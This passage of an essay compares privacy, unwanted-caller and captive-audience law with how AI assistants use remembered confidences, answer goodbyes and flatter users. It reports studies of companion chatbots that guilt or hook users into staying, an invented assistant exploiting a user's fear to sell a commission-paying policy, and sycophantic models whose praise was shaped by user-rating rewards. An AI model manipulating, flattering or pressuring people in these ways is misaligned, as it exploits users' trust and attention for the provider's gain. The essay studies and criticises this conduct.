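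The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed in *Gadelhak v. AT&T* (2020), a case about five unwanted texts. *What's the Buzz about Standing?* (Aimonetti and Talley, 2020) quotes the court's description of an undesired buzz as "an intrusion into peace and quiet". Judge Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the new harm must resemble the old one in kind but need not match it in degree. According to the Minnesota Law Review's *Sample Case Comments* (2022), the court held that the tort covers irritating intrusions as well as spying. Gadelhak still lost, because AT&T's system dialled only numbers from a customer database and so was not the kind of equipment the statute restricted.

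In *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), a case against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, the full Eleventh Circuit reversed the court's earlier position and unanimously held that one unwanted text is a concrete injury. The proposed settlement covered about 1.26 million people, of whom roughly 91,000 had received a single text. GoDaddy's lawyer had conceded that one text a day for thirty days would be offensive enough for the common-law tort. The court replied that the difference between thirty texts and one is a matter of degree, and that Congress may decide what degree deserves a remedy.

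That argument works for standing, but it moves too quickly from thirty messages to one. Hounding involves more than the number of calls, because by the thirtieth the caller has had twenty-nine chances to notice that his calls are unwanted, and ignoring those signals is part of the offence. This is consistent with *Drazen*, which requires only that the harms resemble each other. The court accepted that a single text would not satisfy the tort itself. It is also unclear whether intrusion is the right comparison, since the Fifth Circuit (2021) allowed a suit over an unwanted text by comparing it to a nuisance. Beske (2026), in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, objects to making such comparisons at all because doing so draws judges into decisions that belong to legislatures.

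Like Congress, a provider can set a lower threshold than the common law's requirement of hounding, and treat one unwelcome question as a small fault that becomes serious with repetition. It should count these questions by subject, across conversations. If the assistant asks about Nadia's sister once a week for ten weeks, each conversation contains only one such question, but by the tenth week Nadia could fairly say that the assistant won't leave the matter alone. An assistant that remembers the quarrel must therefore also remember how often it has raised the subject and whether she answered.

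### Company when nobody is watching

The text cases treat an intrusion as something that arrives from outside. In *People Can Be So Fake* (2010), the law professor Ryan Calo argues that technology can also disturb solitude by seeming to be a person. The paper opens with Ms. Dewey, an on-screen librarian for a Microsoft search engine who commented on people's searches and tapped the screen when they were slow to type. Like any search engine, this one presumably kept records, but Calo argues that Ms. Dewey would have affected users even if it had kept none, because people react to human-like machines as though someone were there.

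He supports this with experiments. In one, students answered a career guidance survey presented either as text or by a talking face on the screen. Students who saw the face presented themselves more favourably, revealed less and skipped more questions, even though the researchers had made sure they understood that the face was artificial and that no human would see their answers. In another, Rickenberg and Reeves added an animated character to two websites. Users were more anxious when the character was present. When it seemed to monitor them, they were most anxious and completed fewer tasks, yet they also reported the most trust in the websites. A provider that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily conclude that the monitoring character was an improvement.

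Calo fears that if such characters spread through homes, cars and phones, people will have fewer moments when they can be irritable, curious or foolish without feeling judged. He argues that the law offers little help because the harm is subtle and subjective and users have invited the characters in. Encryption and anonymity do not help either, since the discomfort does not depend on where the data goes.

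The experiments show short-term effects of faces and voices, but the fear of a general loss of solitude is an extrapolation from them. In the career survey, students revealed more in plain text, which was the comparison condition. A typed assistant may therefore pose a different danger, which is that people confide in it as freely as in a diary and find out only later that it can bring up what they wrote. Nadia may have felt alone when she wrote about her sister in the spring, but she learned from the question in the middle of her letter that, in a sense, she had not been.

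Calo also suggests that if a human-like presence makes people more guarded, designers can use it to warn them when a system really is recording. On this view, an assistant should make its memory most noticeable when someone confides in it. A short line saying that the assistant will remember what she said, with a button to prevent it, would help Nadia more than a paragraph in the privacy policy.

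### Where the tort stops

Two features of the tort limit what it can do for Nadia, and the first is consent. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that plaintiffs in most states must show that the defendant acted without authorisation and that they reasonably expected privacy. Nadia volunteered the story of the quarrel, and may well have agreed to let the assistant keep it. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, observes that the simple, conversational form of assistants encourages people to share too much, including their moods and half-finished love letters. The article also expresses the hope that assistants will be like "a helpful friend who doesn't pry". But the tort is built around unauthorised access, so it offers little guidance for an assistant that already knows these things because the user shared them.

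The second is that most of the cases concern gathering information. In *Nader*, the threatening telephone calls did not count as an invasion of privacy, however disturbing, because the callers were not trying to learn anything. The court left Nader to sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which is harder to prove. Courts differ, and DMLP's *Texas Intrusion Law* notes that repeated harassing calls may be an intrusion in Texas. But a claim based only on lost peace can still fail. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes homeowners who sued over an advertisement that, they said, had brought unwanted visitors to their quiet street. They had lost sleep and spent about $20,000 on security, but a Court of Appeal rejected their intrusion claim.

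Two recent lawsuits about AI follow the same pattern, since both complaints concern what a system took in and not what it later said to the person. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal court in Illinois compared secret listening by an AI telephone service to intrusion upon seclusion. The comparison gave the caller standing, but the court dismissed her wiretapping claim because the listening was part of the service's ordinary business. The other suit accuses Google of letting its Gemini assistant analyse people's email by default.

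Judge Breitel, who wrote separately in *Nader*, thought the majority had drawn the boundary too early. He asked whether people are entitled to freedom from grave and offensive intrusions that have no social or economic justification, whatever the intruder hopes to learn. He also suggested that acts that are harmless individually may together invade privacy. His approach would suit assistants better than the majority's, but the court did not apply it.

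### Feelings, health and old confidences

An Alabama case partly covers unprompted questions about feelings. In *Phillips v. Smalley Maintenance Services* (1983), an employee said that her employer had repeatedly questioned her about her sex life. The Alabama Supreme Court held that such questioning could be an intrusion even if the questioner learned nothing, because the demand for an answer was itself the problem. An assistant lacks an employer's power over Nadia, and one gentle question is nowhere near highly offensive. But the case shows why "she didn't have to answer" is an incomplete defence, because Nadia still had to think about her sister to decide not to reply.

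Whether an assistant should ask about a private matter depends largely on who raised it. If Nadia writes that she cannot face the letter because she has been crying all morning, an assistant that asks what is wrong is responding to what she just said. In her actual conversation, the assistant inferred from the tone of a business letter that she was low and supplied the cause from memory. A workable rule would let the assistant ask about feelings the user has expressed in the current conversation. Otherwise, it would wait for the user to raise the subject, unless there were signs of danger. If the user ignores such a question, the assistant should not press it.

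An assistant needs to be more cautious about raising health matters it has inferred, because the user has not disclosed them. Suppose that over three weeks Nadia asks which cheeses are pasteurised, how to settle her stomach in the morning and whether she can postpone a skiing trip. The assistant might work out that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. She asked each question openly, just as Nader walked openly through the city, but Breitel warned about "monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous". Congratulating her would reveal that the assistant had been connecting her questions. The congratulations would be cruel if she had miscarried the day before, and would baffle her if she was asking on behalf of a guest.

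An assistant that infers a user is pregnant can usually help her without mentioning the inference. When she asks about a medicine, it can say that the advice is different for anyone who is or might be pregnant, as the leaflet in the packet would. She gets the warning and can still choose whether to tell the assistant. The provider should also not let the inference influence what it sells her. Advertisements for prams would reveal the inference as plainly as asking her whether she is pregnant, and possibly to anyone else who can see her screen.

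Reusing old confidences is closer to breach of confidence than to intrusion. Warren and Brandeis discuss an 1825 case in which a surgeon tried to stop *The Lancet* from publishing lectures he had given at a London hospital. The court held that pupils could write down every word for their own information but could not publish the lectures for profit. They had received the material lawfully, but for a limited purpose. The comparison is imperfect because Nadia's assistant does not publish what she told it, but the same limit can apply to how it uses the information. She described the quarrel in the spring because she wanted advice about it. The assistant should remember what she said if she returns to the subject, but should not use it when helping with her insurance claim, which is a different purpose.

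Deleting everything after a fixed time would be simpler, and the article on the OECD's site suggests three months as an example. That might have prevented the question about Nadia's sister, but it would also erase the peanut allergy that ought to affect every recipe. Facts that protect someone often stay true for years, whereas news of a quarrel becomes outdated. The assistant did not know whether the two had made up, or whether the sister was still alive. An assistant therefore has good reason not to raise an old emotional matter, but it should not forget a medical fact just because it is old.

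### One confidence put to two uses

In March, while getting help with a prescription form, Nadia mentions that she takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. She adds that she sometimes lies awake afraid of having a bleed while she is alone with her son. The assistant stores both her use of warfarin and her fear.

In September she asks what to take for a headache. The assistant reminds her that she said she takes warfarin, warns her that ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding, and suggests that she ask a pharmacist. She did not invite it to bring up her prescription, a private matter she mentioned six months earlier, but she would want the reminder because an answer that ignored the warfarin would be dangerous. Telling her where the information came from also lets her correct it if she has stopped taking the drug. The assistant does not mention her sleepless nights, because they don't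 affect which painkiller she should take.

In October she asks it to compare travel insurance. The prescription is relevant here too, because an insurer may refuse a claim if she hasn't declared her condition. A good assistant would remind her to declare it. This one instead recommends the most expensive policy, which pays the provider a commission, and says that after all those nights lying awake, she deserves to know that someone will bring her home. The remark is kind and, for all a user can tell, sincere, but her fear doesn't help her judge which policy is better. The assistant mentions her fear because a frightened customer is more likely to buy.

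A court would probably find no intrusion on either occasion, since Nadia disclosed everything herself and nobody else learned of it. A rule against mentioning health would wrongly block the September warning, and a rule requiring only relevance to the topic might allow the October pitch. The drafter can use two narrower tests: whether the remembered detail changes the correct answer to the user's question, and whether the assistant would still mention it if the provider earned nothing from the user's decision. In September, mentioning Nadia's prescription passes both tests. In October, mentioning her fear fails both, though a reminder to declare the prescription, which the assistant left out, would have passed.

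## Accepting a refusal: unwanted callers, captive audiences and goodbyes

When Nadia said she would finish the letter tomorrow, her assistant replied that it would be a shame to stop, and she stayed. A limit on sensitive topics would not have prevented this reply, because it touched on nothing private. If the reply was wrong, it was because she had already said she was going. Since the 1940s, American courts have often dealt with people who keep addressing someone who has said no. Their decisions generally allow a stranger to approach someone but require the stranger to stop if that person refuses.

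### The stranger at the door

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943) concerned an Ohio steel town that had made it an offence to ring doorbells to hand out leaflets. The mayor's court fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for ringing a doorbell to deliver an invitation to a religious meeting. The town had sensible reasons for its rule, since many residents worked nights and slept by day, and burglars sometimes posed as canvassers. The justices struck the rule down because it replaced each householder's judgement with the town's, and punished callers even when the householder was glad to see them. They added that calling from door to door was essential to "the poorly financed causes of little people".

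The town could, however, punish anyone who called at a home against the householder's stated wishes. At least twenty states already had laws against entering land after the owner's warning. The first knock is a nuisance worth tolerating, because without it people would hear only from those they had already invited. That reason doesn't justify a second knock after the householder has refused.

Salespeople have a weaker claim even to a first visit. In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a Louisiana city to bar uninvited sellers of magazine subscriptions from people's homes. Someone drafting an assistant's rules might likewise let it volunteer a correction to Nadia's letter more readily than an offer of the paid plan.

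*Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) concerned the right to refuse mail. Complaints about lewd mail advertising had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year, and Congress had given recipients the power to make a sender stop mailing them. Mail-order companies objected that this violated their freedom of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". Recipients did not have to justify themselves, and could use the law even against a dry goods catalogue if they chose to call it provocative.

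A lower court had read the law as banning only advertisements similar to the first one. The justices rejected that reading, partly because householders would have had to check each new envelope from the sender to see whether the contents were still objectionable. An assistant gives its user the same work when it treats a reworded offer as a new question. If Nadia turns down the paid plan on Monday and the assistant offers it again on Tuesday, this time leading with a discount, she has to refuse it again.

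These cases decided how far a government may go to protect people from unwanted speech. Trespass laws and statutes, rather than these cases, made persistence a wrong in itself. No such law covers a plea inside a conversation, so the drafter is only borrowing an idea here.

### Saying no by telephone and text

Refusing telephone calls takes a more elaborate system, because the caller may be a computer working through a list. Americans can refuse most sales calls in advance by putting their numbers on a national do-not-call register, much as they might post a notice on the front door. People who agreed to automated messages also need a way to withdraw their consent, and the rules for doing so have changed repeatedly.

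The FCC (2024), the federal communications regulator, proposed in a draft order that people could withdraw consent by any reasonable means and that callers must comply within ten business days. A caller could send one text confirming the refusal if it contained no marketing. JD Supra reports that the adopted rules list replies that always count as a refusal: stop, quit, end, revoke, opt out, cancel and unsubscribe.

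The regulator also planned to make one refusal end every automated call and text that required consent, but it postponed this part while it reconsidered. As Mondaq explains, someone who replies "stop" to an advertisement may still want fraud alerts and appointment reminders. *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a narrower version was due to replace it on 25 November 2026. Callers may now apply a refusal of one kind of informational message to that kind only, and may name a single method for refusing.

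Refusal by category suits an assistant because Nadia should be able to stop the "weekly reflection" without losing the fraud alert. But the provider defines the categories, and if it adds a "monthly look back" and a "Sunday check-in", she has to refuse three times. Householders were spared that kind of repeated refusal in *Rowan*. The drafter should group messages by purpose, so that when Nadia refuses one message meant to bring her back, she refuses every message with that purpose.

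Requiring people to refuse in one set way is harder to justify for an AI assistant than for a system that recognises only keywords, which may need such a rule. An assistant that can draft an insurance claim can also understand "please leave me alone with these", and it can comply immediately, without needing ten business days to update a list.

Quiet hours protect people who have not yet refused anything. The long-standing federal rule bars sales calls before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone, so Satish M (2026), in *SMS Compliance Basics*, tells marketers to go by the recipient's clock. The extent to which such protections cover texts is disputed. Law360's *7th Circ. Says TCPA Do-Not-Call Rule Doesn't Cover Texts* reports that a federal appeals court has limited the statute's do-not-call restrictions to telephone calls. A provider writing its own rules has no reason to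 make that distinction, because a text can wake someone too. Quiet hours are only a minimum protection, since the bedtime buzz could easily have come within the permitted hours.

### "Music as you ride"

A householder can close the door on an unwanted caller, but the courts had more trouble with cases involving people who could neither leave nor avoid hearing. The leading case is *Pollak*, which concerned radio on Washington's streetcars.

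In 1948 Capital Transit, which ran nearly all the city's streetcars and buses, agreed to let a radio company install loudspeakers in them. By October 1949, 212 vehicles had loudspeakers, with 1,500 planned. They played mostly music, interrupted about every five minutes by a short commercial. The radio station told advertisers that it was "delivering a guaranteed audience". In a brochure, the radio company's parent firm promised equipment that raised the volume by about 25 per cent for commercials. Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, complained that they could no longer easily read or talk on journeys they had to make for work. The local utilities commission held hearings and let the broadcasts continue.

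The passengers won in the D.C. Circuit's *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951). Judge Edgerton wrote that the broadcasts had "replaced freedom of attention with forced listening", and that freedom of attention was part of the liberty the Fifth Amendment protects. That amendment restrains only the government, but he found that the government was involved because Congress had given the company a virtual monopoly and the commission had approved the loudspeakers. He reasoned that passengers who enjoyed the programmes had no right to make others hear them. He limited his decision to commercials and announcements and left open whether occasional music alone would be lawful.

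The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1952. Justice Burton agreed that the government was involved closely enough for the Constitution to matter. But he treated the claim as a privacy claim, and held that people have less privacy on a bus than at home. He cited a survey in which 76.3 per cent of passengers favoured the radio and 6.6 per cent did not. Only 3 per cent still objected when the interviewer asked whether they would defer to the majority. In Burton's view, one passenger could not override everyone else, any more than one passenger could stop the company from moving a bus stop. Caputo regards the switch from attention to privacy as a missed opportunity, and notes that the word "attention" appears in none of the justices' opinions.

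Justice Black would have forbidden news, speeches and propaganda, but not music. Justice Frankfurter took no part because, as a "victim of the practice", he felt too strongly about it.

Justice Douglas, dissenting, called the riders a captive audience, present "as a matter of necessity, not of choice". People can switch off a radio at home or walk out of a restaurant, he wrote, but a streetcar rider can only listen or try not to. He accepted that passengers must put up with the noise of a crowd, but objected to imposing more on them. He feared that whoever could force music on people could later force politics on them. Courts and scholars have cited the case more than 1,000 times, as much for the dissent as for the majority, according to an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. Shapiro, in *Captive Audience*, traces the idea of protecting such listeners to Douglas.

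The majority's main reason does not apply to assistants. A loudspeaker, like the church bell in *Rogers*, reaches everyone or no one, but an assistant can stop pleading with Nadia and continue with users who like it. So even if 93 per cent of users said in a survey that they didn't mind the pleas, that would not justify using them on her.

### Who can turn away

Later decisions depended largely on how easily people could avoid the message. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), a man had walked through a Los Angeles courthouse in a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, partly because anyone offended could look away.

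In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), a candidate for state office wanted to advertise on a city's public transport, which accepted commercial advertisements but not political ones. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the city to refuse the advertisement, and counted "the risk of imposing upon a captive audience" among the city's legitimate concerns. The lead opinion also quoted an older remark that a radio can be turned off but a streetcar placard cannot. The result is odd, because the same riders still had to look at the commercial advertisements. A placard is also easier to ignore than a loudspeaker, because a rider who is reading can keep reading.

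*Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) began after anti-abortion protesters picketed a doctor's house in Wisconsin. The Court upheld a ban on picketing aimed at a particular home, because the people inside could not readily escape the protest. The protesters could still march through the neighbourhood.

*Heffron v. International Society for Krishna Consciousness* (1981) concerned a Minnesota State Fair rule that confined anyone selling or handing out literature to a booth. The Supreme Court upheld it as a time, place or manner rule because it kept the crowds moving. The rule also made refusal easier, since a visitor can walk past a booth without saying no to anybody. An offer of a paid plan is likewise easier to refuse when it appears in a fixed corner of the screen than when the assistant makes it in conversation.

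### Whether an assistant's user is captive

Nadia seems about as free as the people in the courthouse. She can quickly close the app, or delete it and install a competitor's, and Congress has not given her provider a monopoly.

The comparison weakens when the user needs the assistant. An employee whose company handles all expenses through an assistant, or a pupil whose school sets homework in one, is in much the same position as the streetcar rider. Nadia has more choice, but in the middle of a claim she can escape the plea only by giving up the help, as Pollak could have escaped the radio by walking to work. She has also read the plea before she can ignore it, as with the question about her sister.

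Attachment can make leaving even harder. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI systems, and 13 of the participants also shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps, which offer simulated friendship or romance, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. One man decided to give up an app called Kindroid but went back because its characters moved and gestured so convincingly.

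A user's attachment to an assistant becomes relevant to captivity when the provider has encouraged it and then uses it to make leaving painful. Attachment alone does not make a user captive, since people are also attached to their close friends. When the provider uses attachment this way, the user can still leave, but the provider is partly responsible for the pain of leaving.

A drafter can deal with goodbyes without first deciding whether users are captive. The householders in *Rowan* were hardly captive, since they could have thrown the catalogues away, but their refusal was still binding. Nadia's refusal should be binding too. Captivity matters more before anyone has refused. A pupil who must use the school's assistant has not accepted its promotions by staying silent, so the assistant should not make any.

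### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when someone tries to leave a conversation with a chatbot. It first checks whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, by searching old conversations for 60 farewell expressions. At least one appeared in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Software can therefore often detect from a goodbye that a user is about to leave, while there is still time to respond.

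They then tested six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a prewritten farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and which of six tactics it used. They almost always agreed, and the analysis excluded replies on which they differed. The abstract uses the phrase "real farewells", but no human user was leaving. The conversations are evidence of how the apps behave, and measuring the effect on people required a separate test.

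PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59 per cent of the farewells, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.ai to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, never did. The paper's average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is about 31 per cent. Flourish shows that a companion app can respond to goodbyes without manipulation, but we can't tell from one app whether its mission or something else about its design made the difference.

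In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was in the apps and how long participants stayed after seeing it in the experiment.

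| Reply to the farewell | What it does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
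| Restraint | Speaks as if the user needs permission to leave | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye | Wishes the user well | None | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined tactics. Nadia's assistant used the commonest one, premature exit.

All five tactics also led people to write more. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a plain goodbye and 3.6 after the hint that they would miss something ("before you go, I want to say one more thing").

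### Anger, curiosity and politeness

Participants rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people longer. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers had not expected much guilt after a single short chat, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

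The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the five tactics. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent of the replies were polite, including some to chatbots that had begged or pretended to grab the person's arm. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

This is the study's most direct evidence that such replies keep people in a conversation after they have said they intend to leave, but it has limits. The software decided when participants said goodbye, so some may have been happy to stay, and the largest average effect was less than 90 seconds. The 250 conversations also exclude everyone who left without another word. Even so, small delays add up across millions of users.

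The team repeated the test of the hint with a representative sample of 1,160 Americans. The hint worked again, equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It made people more curious but did not make them enjoy themselves more.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, restraint scored 74, emotional neglect 70 and a neutral reply 46. The hint, which had held people longest, scored lowest at 43, even though readers found it more manipulative than the neutral reply. A provider that waits for users to complain or cancel will probably remove the begging and keep the hint.

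### Other evidence of users being held back

Companions also apply pressure over longer periods than an experiment can cover. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that followed every answer with another question. One woman decided after her exams to delete her companion, and its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a character modelled on a mentally ill figure in a book, and it threatened to kill itself. She said the threat left her afraid to try such a relationship again. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are.

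The pressure can come from the app's interface instead of the language model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) recorded and annotated the screens of five companion apps and found "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, in all five. In one of them, HiWaifu, closing a chat always brought up a suggestion to talk to similar characters. A rule that covers only what the assistant writes would miss that pop-up.

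*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely both to flirt and to keep talking. Even so, a provider that rewards long conversations has reason to check whether it is also rewarding expressions of romantic interest.

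*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that companion platforms treat relationships as indefinite by default, and that an ending helps users move on when they choose it themselves and it is clearly final. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and show no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

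Most of this evidence concerns AI companions, which De Freitas and colleagues chose because their makers sell an emotional bond. An assistant that writes insurance letters may plead less often, but its provider would have to test it at scale to find out. The hint, however, worked on strangers after five minutes, without an emotional bond.

### Three replies to "I have to go"

Suppose that at twenty to ten Nadia writes "I have to go", with the letter half finished and due on Friday.

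The assistant could say goodnight, tell her that it has saved the draft, and add that the letter still needs the date of the accident. This breaks no rule, and it tells her what she will need tomorrow without asking her a question. If the letter were due at midnight, the assistant should say so in the same message, because she may have forgotten and would want to know before leaving.

It could instead say that before she goes, there is something about her policy she will want to hear. This breaks the rule in *Rowan*, because she has already decided to leave and now has to decide again. The assistant also withholds the information that would help her decide. If the policy excludes water damage, the assistant can tell her so in one sentence and let her judge whether it can wait. A drafter can require the assistant to give any last-minute information in full in its goodbye, so that nobody has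 to stay to receive it.

Or it could say, "Already? I love our evenings together, and I'll be here on my own until you're back." This breaks the same rule and adds a false reason for staying, because the assistant does not spend the night waiting for her. It also exploits the politeness that kept people talking to Jessie. The longer Nadia has used the assistant, the more such a reply is likely to harm her, and the closer she is to being a captive audience.

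Her assistant's actual plea, that it would be a shame to stop just then, was milder than the guilt appeal. A friend might have said the same, with some reason, since work is often easier to finish than to resume. But she had not asked for encouragement, and she knew better than the assistant what else she had to do that evening.

If she had asked the assistant at eight o'clock to keep her working until ten, however, it could remind her once that she had asked for this and that twenty minutes were left. If she says goodnight again, the assistant should accept it, because she can withdraw her earlier request. Unless she asked for a reminder, a notification at half past ten asking whether she is ready to continue is like a caller knocking again after being turned away.

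### A user in danger

Now suppose Nadia writes that her son would be better off without her, and then says goodbye. An assistant that sees signs of danger should respond to them, even though she has said she is leaving, rather than just wish her a good night. The D.C. Circuit defended freedom of attention but accepted that a government may compel attention in exceptional circumstances.

The assistant should ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, tell her how to reach a crisis line or the emergency services, and suggest she call someone who can be with her. It should not plead that it needs her or promise to reveal something if she stays. The aim is to get her to human help, so the reply has succeeded if she closes the app to call her sister. Providers cannot assume their products already do this, because De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companion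 apps often gave inadequate or even harmful answers to users in a crisis.

An assistant that makes an exception for danger will also question people who are safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a million goodbyes come from people in danger. The assistant recognises 90 of them and wrongly suspects danger in 1 per cent of the rest, which is 9,999 people. Only about one in 112 of those it questions is in danger. It should still ask, because a needless question takes only a few seconds and someone could die if it fails to ask when it should. But the reply has to be acceptable to the other 111, some of whom only meant that they were sick of the insurance form. It should be short, and the assistant should believe someone who explains that she is fine, unless something else she has said is concerning.

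In some emergencies the safest course is to let the user go. If a woman describing her violent partner suddenly writes "I have to go," she may have heard him come in. Another question would keep her at the screen, and a notification ten minutes later could show him what she had been writing about. The assistant should stop at once, send nothing to her phone, and have a helpline number ready if she comes back.

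## Flattery that the user welcomes: sycophancy and undue influence

Nadia was pleased when her assistant called her letter to the insurer outstanding, but the letter didn't make clear what she wanted. She would have learned this only when the insurer wrote back to ask. Nuisance law assumes a neighbour who objects, and the rule on unwanted callers assumes a householder who has said no. Neither fits a user who chooses to open the app, enjoys its answers and might well prefer flattery to a more accurate answer.

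The doctrine of undue influence is more useful here because the people it protects from an abuse of trust often agreed willingly. Whether an assistant's flattery deserves similar treatment depends partly on how much it changes what people believe and do.

### What flattering replies do to people

Early research mostly measured whether a model would agree with a user who was wrong. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether five assistants would match users' views, give in to them on facts or repeat their mistakes. They traced this behavior to training that rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones. Those assistants are now obsolete, and researchers have since broadened their focus from facts to conduct.

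Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

The researchers tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general advice questions, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48 per cent more than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer of every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park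 that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects on people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments asked people to imagine themselves in someone else's dispute, and found larger effects. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

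People nevertheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Participants often called it "objective" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

These experiments measured opinions and intentions just after a single reply or conversation, so they do not show whether people later apologised. They compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. An assistant that does not mention a flaw may therefore seem to approve of the work.

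Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's view. If Nadia did ask for advice about her sister, an assistant could strengthen her sense of grievance without saying anything false, by discussing only Nadia's side.

### The update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the updated model uncritically praised almost any idea a user proposed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

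OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI says that its standard tests looked good before it released the update, and that the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let problems of this kind block future releases even when user trials go well. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the withdrawal,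 attributes the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback.

The episode also shows that users do not welcome all flattery. Complaints spread within days, because praise for every idea soon stops meaning anything. A model that praised users only somewhat too much might have passed the same trial and stayed in use for months.

### Measurements of newer models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations. From a sample of a million chats in March and April 2026, the company picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude gave praise in proportion to merit, spoke frankly and held its position when challenged. The grader marked 9 per cent of the conversations as sycophantic, but 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those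 about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12 per cent of the total, so these figures imply that they made up about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

Pressure from users increased the rate of sycophancy, which was 18 per cent when they pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not. Anthropic used such exchanges to design training for its next models, including Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. The company had also made other changes, so it could not say how much the training had contributed. In one conversation, a user wanted praise for some writing, then asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. An older model flattered the user, while the newer Mythos Preview declined to give an estimate because it had too little information.

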